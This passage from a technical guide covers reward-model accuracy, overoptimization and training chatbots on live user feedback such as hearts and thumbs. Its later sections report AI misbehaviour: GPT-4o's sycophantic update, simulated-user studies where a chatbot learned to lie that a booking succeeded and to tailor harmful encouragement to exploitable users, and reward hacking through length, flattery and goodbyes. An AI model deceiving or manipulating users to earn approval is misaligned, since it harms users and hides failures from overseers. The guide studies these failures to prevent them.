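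| Training comparisons | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half on-policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None on-policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfect ranker raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the true reward eventually levels off or falls when the reward model is wrong.

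The table also shows that a public test can mislead. The reward model trained without on-policy data scores 13 points higher on UltraFeedback responses than the one trained only on on-policy data, but 7 points lower on the responses it would score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of results produced poor policies and tended to lead to overoptimization.

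When researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for every policy. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed for a simplified policy that wrong scores barely matter on responses the policy almost never writes, or on ones that already score below its average, and that some errors even help. Suppose a medical assistant often answers the ibuprofen question with "ask your pharmacist", which is safe but not very useful, and rarely gives a full explanation. An accurate reward model would score the short answer above average, and training could get stuck making it more common. A reward model that wrongly scored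 it low would push the policy toward the full explanation sooner.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes involving below-average responses. They tested it on 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Scores on RewardBench 2 were much worse predictors than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

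| Study | Reward models | How the policy used them | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Little link above a middling score |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.32 on M-RewardBench, above 0.77 on its own benchmark |
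| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

For a team planning reinforcement learning, a public benchmark is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the rest, the team should measure accuracy on its own prompts with responses from its current policy. It can also compare the variance of each candidate's scores across about ten responses to the same prompt, which requires no human labels. The most direct test is to do a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates and have people compare responses from the resulting policies. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points.

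### How overoptimization develops

Best-of-n results and short training runs can look good even when a longer run would end badly. Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point, using the gold reward model described earlier. They express the distance as

d = √(KL divergence from the starting policy)

and count the starting policy's true reward as zero. The results followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

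best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly the true reward rises with distance, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Their values depend on the method, the reward model and its training data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of responses drawn:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

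With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, drawing 6 responses gives a distance of about 1 and a true reward of about 0.75. The true reward peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which is 2 here. Reaching that distance takes about 150 responses and gives a true reward of 1. At 22,000 responses, the distance is 3 and the true reward has fallen back to 0.75. The team would have used thousands of times more computing than with 6 responses to get the same true reward, even though the reward model's scores had kept rising.

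Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning puts the peak at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), but it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One of their prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Individual prompts therefore don't follow the curve exactly, and the decline appears in the average over many prompts.

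Two things go wrong as the policy moves away from its starting point. First, high scores are partly luck. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus random error, and the two vary equally, then on average only half of any gain in score is real. This error makes gains smaller than they look, but it would not make the true reward fall. The fall probably comes from the second problem, which is that the policy produces responses unlike those that people compared. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

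Larger reward models had lower β, so they could withstand more optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be used for the other.

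More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this effect. A planner needs such a formula to decide how far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model trained on a given amount of data.

### How far the data can take the policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied such a formula in September 2026. They treat training as a problem of selection, in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the policy has to find good ones. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget (the largest KL divergence that the team allows) and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

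σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. At best, the data identify the best of these. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so setting N = 2pM gives the limit set by the data. Similarly, a KL budget of K lets the policy pick the best of roughly e^K candidates. The smaller of the two pools limits the gain.

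They also proved that this limit is nearly achievable. If a team compares every pair within a fixed set of responses, the comparisons reveal the full ranking of that set, and a policy that uses this ranking can get within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. Leaving out the constants, the best achievable gain grows as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 user prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each reward model to select one of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward at any n.

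In the main case, the square root of log M fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Growth in proportion to M had an R² of only 0.571, and growth in proportion to the square root of M had an R² of 0.803. When about a third of the labels were reversed, the square root of log M still fitted with an R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models.

The formula gives a way to compare two purchases. When the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the gains depend on these values:

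| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase over the previous row | Cost of the added comparisons at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.757 | | |
| 20,000 | 3.147 | 0.390 | $90,000 |
| 200,000 | 3.494 | 0.347 | $900,000 |

Going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons produces about 89% of the gain from going from 2,000 to 20,000, but costs ten times as much. The relative gain is even smaller if the comparisons carry over poorly between prompts. With p at 1%, the same calculation using log(pM) gives about 80%.

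These figures have several limitations. The gold reward model replaced human raters throughout, so the experiment did not test real raters, whose errors are less random than simulated ones. The researchers also did not train a policy. They selected among the starting model's responses, or reweighted them to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. A typical project collects one or a few comparisons per prompt, so 600 comparisons would cover far more prompts.

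The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. Log M fitted the main case almost as well, at 0.990, and did slightly better in the noisy runs with the smallest reward model. If log M is right, the second tenfold increase adds as much as the first, rather than 89% as much. Under either formula, each tenfold increase adds about as much as the last or slightly less.

### Stopping in time

A team with little data should train its policy less far. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of what the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If p is 1%, extra budget stops helping at a KL divergence of about 3.7 with 2,000 comparisons, 6.0 with 20,000 and 8.3 with 200,000. Nobody knows p for a real project, so a team can't use these numbers as settings. The differences between them are more useful, because ten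 times as many comparisons add log 10, or about 2.3, to the budget whatever p is. In best-of-n, the number of responses can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team that gets its best results with n at 100 should try about 25 if its next project has a quarter of the data.

For reinforcement learning, the team has to find the stopping point by experiment. It can save copies of the policy at several distances from the starting model and have people compare each copy's responses with the starting model's on the same prompts. The team could instead use a stronger KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

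Stopping early helps little if the reward model has learned almost nothing, as with Gao and colleagues' models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. In that case, the team should collect more data before training the policy.

Collecting comparisons in rounds lets the policy be optimized further. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to a project that trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons k times, which adds β × d × log k to the true reward. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. Even a much smaller benefit would favor spreading a label budget over several versions of the policy.

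During training, a team should watch for these signs that the policy has gone too far:

- The reward keeps rising while human ratings or outside tests stay flat or fall. This is what happened to the policy that Lai and colleagues trained with RRM-32B.
- Responses keep getting longer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised scores mainly by lengthening responses, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
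- Skills outside the reward model's main subject get worse. One of Lai and colleagues' policies rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on a test of everyday requests but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on competition mathematics.
- A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, stops agreeing that the responses are improving. It needs to be independent, because two models trained on the same data may share the same blind spots.
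- Accuracy falls on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. A few hundred labels will reveal a large drop.
- The same phrases, formatting or flattery turn up in answers to unrelated prompts. Lambert notes that overoptimization amplifies biases already present in the preference data.

A team can monitor length and reward at every step for free and use them to decide when to pay for human comparisons. A rise in length alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since some prompts need fuller answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of 15 versions of its social chat models, describes testing both offline and with live users at each step to catch overfitting. When human comparisons confirm a decline, the team should go back to the last saved policy that people preferred and collect new comparisons of its responses. Continuing to train against the old reward model would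 widen the gap between its scores and people's preferences.

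## Learning from the users of a live product

Developers of a live product can collect user reactions to its current model all day without paying raters. These reactions are on-policy data, and they come from the people the developers want to serve. But they are unreliable labels, because most users never react and those who do often can't tell whether an answer is correct. When companies rewarded their models for such reactions, one model began flattering users and another kept saying goodbye to them.

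### From a reaction to a reward

A paid rater usually compares two responses, but a user usually sees one and either taps a heart or doesn't. The Bradley-Terry loss needs a pair, so developers train a classifier instead. The classifier scores the response given the conversation, and the same logistic curve converts the score into the predicted chance of a reaction. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to what the user did.

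Suppose the classifier predicts a 20% chance that a user will tap the heart on an answer to the ibuprofen question. The loss is 1.61 if she does and 0.22 if she doesn't. Her silence counts against the answer, even if she was satisfied and just closed the app.

Developers can use the classifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, as a filter for choosing which responses to train on, or as a forecast of how users will react to a new model.

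Ratings of single responses carry less information than comparisons between pairs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured how much less, using Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. They randomly kept one response from each pair and labeled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a standard reward model, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is a best case, because the original raters had seen both responses before choosing.

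### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's AI chatbot lets users react to a response with a heart. Han and colleagues at Meta wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down, they were 7% lower.

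These are correlations, although the analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. People who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer, so a model that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

About 0.1% of responses received a heart. The training set contained 1 million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts. Collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million responses, or about 27 years for a product that generates 10,000 responses a day. Raising the share of hearts in the training set from 0.1% to 10% also inflates the classifier's predictions. A predicted 10% chance of a heart corresponds to about 0.1% in live use, though the ranking of responses should stay the same.

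On later conversations, the classifier scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. It also predicted well how new models would change how often users gave hearts. When ten models answered the same 10,000 prompts, their average classifier scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta saw in live tests. However, the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

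They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, varying only the weight on hearts. A helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
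| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The live test covered at least a million prompts per version. At a 0.1% heart rate, that is about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, so the gains are roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The 95% range for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one user can give many hearts. Detecting a 5% gain would take about 6.4 million prompts per version, according to the formula for separate test sets in the previous section.

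If the helpfulness scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the drop of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the drop of 0.07 means about 52%.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, usually when the user's message was unclear. This came from the training data, in which people often gave a heart as they left, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. That version also became more cheerful, and the rate at which users gave it hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

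Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two. A needless goodbye would then earn no reward.

### CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team relied less on user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. It aimed to increase engagement, measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all).

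After each release, the team sampled users' conversations and filtered them for privacy and safety. It removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones would not dominate. Trained annotators then compared responses by how engaging they were, and the team used their choices to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the main reward.

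The team also trained classifiers for five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. It ended up using only the first and the thumbs up, and only as extra scores when choosing which of several sampled responses to train on. The paper gives four reasons for not using these classifiers as a direct reward in reinforcement learning:

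- Users react late. They tend to skip the thumbs up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Thumbs up cluster at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The classifier therefore rewards flattery.
- Approval rates vary by type of task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can predict approval by recognizing the task, without judging the response.
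- Satisfaction carries over from earlier turns, so a mediocre response in a pleasant conversation gets a high score.

Differences in approval rates between tasks can raise a classifier's score a lot. Suppose users approve of 90% of the role-play responses they rate and 50% of the images, and rate equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognized only the task would rank an approved response above a disapproved one 74% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score on mixed conversations, like the 85% for Meta's heart classifier, can therefore be weak evidence that a classifier judges responses well. Comparing several responses to the same prompt is a better test, because the task and the earlier turns are then identical.

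In a typical live test, the team gave the new version to 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the current version. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Better training caused only part of the increase. In version 9, for example, letting characters make images on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

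Version 12 was the clearest failure. Before each release, the team calculated how often the reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers, so by the reward model's scores it had become worse on the internal prompts. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

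The team concluded that it had trained the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. It now keeps win rates below 65%, and ideally at 60%, though another passage of the paper gives the limit as 70%. It also treats a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. The failure was one reason the team decided to use its user-signal classifiers only for selecting responses.

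One failure in one product is weak evidence for an exact limit. The 27-point gap between the two win rates is probably a more useful warning for other teams, who can check for such a gap before any user sees the new model.

### Complaints and thanks in chat logs

Users also give feedback in words, for instance by asking a chatbot to add a missing axis label to a chart it made. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They labeled every user turn in 109 conversations and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later turns.

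Praise was rarer and sometimes misleading. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reward those answers too.

They therefore tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 exchanges from each collection in which the user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, once with the complaint in view and once without it. Then they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users. The results for WildChat were:

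| Test and model | Before training | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the harder ones. With LMSYS conversations, only one of the two models improved on the short questions, and both did worse on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the request is already clear. Errors in finding the complaints may also have contributed. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every turn in the hand-checked conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the turns it flagged contained none.

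Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such experiments undervalue feedback because AI graders miss the improvement. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked models to revise the answers. A large model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised its rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%.

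In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to reward changes in style over corrections to content.

GPT-4 graded both of Liu and colleagues' tests, so the same bias could account for some of the loss on WildBench. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model. Their automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed also agreed poorly with a human annotator on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train a model on complaints and have people with the relevant expertise grade the results.

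Politeness also makes user feedback harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night on the day's attempts that seemed to satisfy simulated users. One version of the system treated polite thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed nearly as well as training on the true outcomes, but by day 60 their performance had declined because the system accepted too few examples.

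Even interpreting a user's words perfectly doesn't help if the user can't see the result. On tasks where simulated customers couldn't check whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the accepted examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen may thank it for a fluent, wrong answer because they can't tell that it's wrong.

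### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic: its responses favored pleasing users over honesty or the users' interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

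The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users can favor agreeable answers. This early assessment did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

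OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good.

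OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, users were more likely to return daily to the version that stood out in live tests. Measuring how often people return would therefore have favored the update. Meta's argument for hearts, that they are associated with higher retention, has the same weakness.

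### Models that learn to manipulate their raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs up and thumbs down could teach a model worse ways of earning approval than flattery. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

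In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

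Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from the way they described themselves and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training produces this split because it earns approval from both groups. The trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

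Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

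The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and included no real users, so these results show what can happen but not how often. Paid annotators can also be manipulated, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic, privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the assistant. For example, the assistant sometimes confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. False beliefs were the most common severe problem,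 with severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether training on these ratings makes the problem worse, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Still, a reward based on thumbs up would favor these conversations. Using trained annotators instead would not fully solve this, since a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

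### Which uses hold up

User feedback still offers things that paid ratings can't. If users gave heart reactions at the rate Meta's did, a product that generates a million responses a day would collect about 1,000 hearts a day, though few organizations have that much traffic. Users also ask questions that matter to them, and only they know what they wanted from the answer. A team can get much of this benefit without using approval as a reward.

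The safest use is to take prompts from users and judgments from annotators. This method doesn't use users' reactions, so the biases in thumbs and hearts don't affect it. In one experiment, *CharacterFlywheel* compared two copies of the same model, one trained on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

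The annotators' comparisons still become outdated quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 scored 72.5% on September's data but only 57.2% on October's. After the team added October's comparisons to the training data, a new reward model scored 72.1% on October's data.

Complaints and thumbs-down ratings help a team find failures. The team can send the conversations that contain them to annotators or experts, who decide whether the user was right and what a better answer would be. They should also separate general faults from personal preferences. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, an AI model judged that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

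A classifier trained on user signals can also help check a model before release. Meta's heart classifier predicted live reactions well enough to flag a model that users would like less. An unfavorable forecast is a good reason to hold back a release, but a favorable one is not enough to approve it, since GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well with real users. Developers also need to test for sycophancy and accuracy, and the people who run expert reviews need the authority to stop a release.

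Using a user-signal classifier to help select training responses is riskier, but *CharacterFlywheel* shows that it can be part of a process that works. Annotators' preferences should remain the main score, and the team should watch for diverging win rates. Using the classifier as a direct reward has the weakest support. When Han and colleagues gave it a small weight, they got a modest gain, but helpfulness fell slightly and goodbyes became more common. A team that tries this should limit it to tone and exclude conversations about health, relationships or personal crises, as well as any task whose outcome the user cannot see.

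## Getting access to real users and their conversations

A team without a product has no users to collect feedback from, and a team with a new product has few. Because most people never rate a response, a small product can take years to gather as much feedback as paid raters could supply in a week. The users who do give feedback are not typical. Privacy law and contracts also limit what a team may do with users' conversations. Teams without their own users can turn to public chat logs, recruited panels, partner institutions or simulated users, but none of these fully replaces a live product.

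### How long a small product has to wait

Suppose, as an illustration, that a pilot chatbot gives 1,000 responses a day and the team wants 2,000 labels. That is roughly the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to beat guessing. The wait is

days = labels needed / (responses per day × share of responses that users rate)

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often developers at Google rated responses from an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, 372 developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of 36,000 responses, or 0.6%. The heart reactions that Han and colleagues studied were even rarer.

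| Signal | Share of responses | Labels per day | Days to reach 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | 6 | 333 |
| Hearts on Meta's chatbot | 0.1% | 1 | 2,000 |
| Positive or negative tone in the developer's next message | About 8% | 80 | 25 |

The last row comes from an AI model that checked each developer's next message for signs of approval or annoyance. This method shortens the wait from most of a year to less than a month, but the labels are rougher. The model's labels matched those of two researchers 75% of the time, and about seven in eight of the signals were negative. Nam and colleagues also had to add a step to stop the model from treating pasted error messages as complaints.

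Even 333 days is optimistic, because the 200 ratings came from only about 120 conversations. At that rate, the pilot would need 600 days to collect ratings from 2,000 different conversations.

A pilot would also need about 650 users as active as these developers to produce 1,000 responses a day. The developers were regular users, since the study left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, about half of the assistant's users. A hospital pilot with 100 equally active clinicians would produce about 150 responses a day and need six years to collect 2,000 thumbs ratings.

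The model will change long before then. If a team that collects six ratings a day releases a new version every month, each version receives about 180 ratings. A new product is therefore hard to improve at first, because it needs a better model to attract users and needs feedback from users to improve the model.

Asking users for judgments is much faster than waiting for them. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about a minute per comparison, so 2,000 comparisons would take about 34 hours. A team can also show its pilot users two responses and ask them to choose. If each of the 100 clinicians did this twice a day, the team would have 2,000 comparisons in ten working days. Nam and colleagues say users rarely give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because doing so interrupts their work. Requests for comparisons interrupt it too, so the team should agree with users beforehand on how many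 to make.

### How self-selection distorts the sample

People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely than others to leave a rating. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes this pattern in online reviews, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines it in ratings of language models. The second paper cites a live system whose ratings implied that 34% of its responses were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. Dissatisfied users would have to rate responses about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap. The example comes from a defensive publication, which companies use to stop others from patenting a method, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

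A team can correct part of the bias if it weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. Suppose billing questions make up 20% of conversations but 60% of ratings, and users approve of 40% of the rated billing answers and 80% of the others. The unweighted approval rate is 56%, and the weighted rate is 72%.

This correction assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. If they aren't, we can't tell from the ratings alone how good the answers are. A topic with many thumbs down may have bad answers, or it may have good answers and a few users who always complain.

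Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections for selective rating on a public dataset, using simulated users and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The uncorrected average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough figures for how often thumbs up arrive and how far thumbs down outnumber them. Versions without those figures were off by 22 to 33 points.

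A simpler method is to have annotators judge 400 responses chosen at random. The margin of error is then at most 5 percentage points, regardless of which users click the feedback buttons. Annotators may not know what a user wanted, so the team should also ask a random sample of users a short question.

The sample changes again as people leave. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers who stopped using the assistant had written more negative messages in the preceding weeks than those who stayed. The correlation was only 0.15, so tone explained about 2% of the variation in who returned, but even a weak tendency can build up over several rounds of training. Suppose 100 users want short answers, 100 want detailed ones, and the model writes at length. If half of those who want short answers leave, two-thirds of the remaining users prefer detail. A model trained on their reactions will write even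 longer answers and may drive away more of the people who wanted short ones.

Logs contain nothing from people who never tried the product. These people may distrust AI, speak a language the product handles badly, or not know it exists. A school that offers an optional tutoring chatbot, for example, may hear mostly from confident students. To learn what the others need, the team has to recruit them directly. It should also contact people who stopped using the product.

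### Privacy law and partners' agreements

Conversations often contain personal data even when no name appears, because users mention their jobs, families and health. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for using such data. A team can ask for consent, which users may later withdraw, or rely on legitimate interest, which allows it to use the data without users' agreement if it can justify doing so.

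The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) explains how its three-step test for legitimate interest applies to AI models:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
- The team must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. A team that needs only the rated response and the message before it would struggle to justify storing a year of conversations.
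- The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the team's interest. This depends partly on whether users could reasonably expect the use, so a clear notice beside the rating button helps.

Mistakes at this stage can affect the finished model. The EDPB's position is that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people may be able to extract the data from it. It also expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A startup with poor consent records could therefore lose customers as well as data.

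EU law may soon become more permissive. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU describes in *Digital rulebook* (2026) as a simplification of data protection and privacy rules. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality has been disputed.

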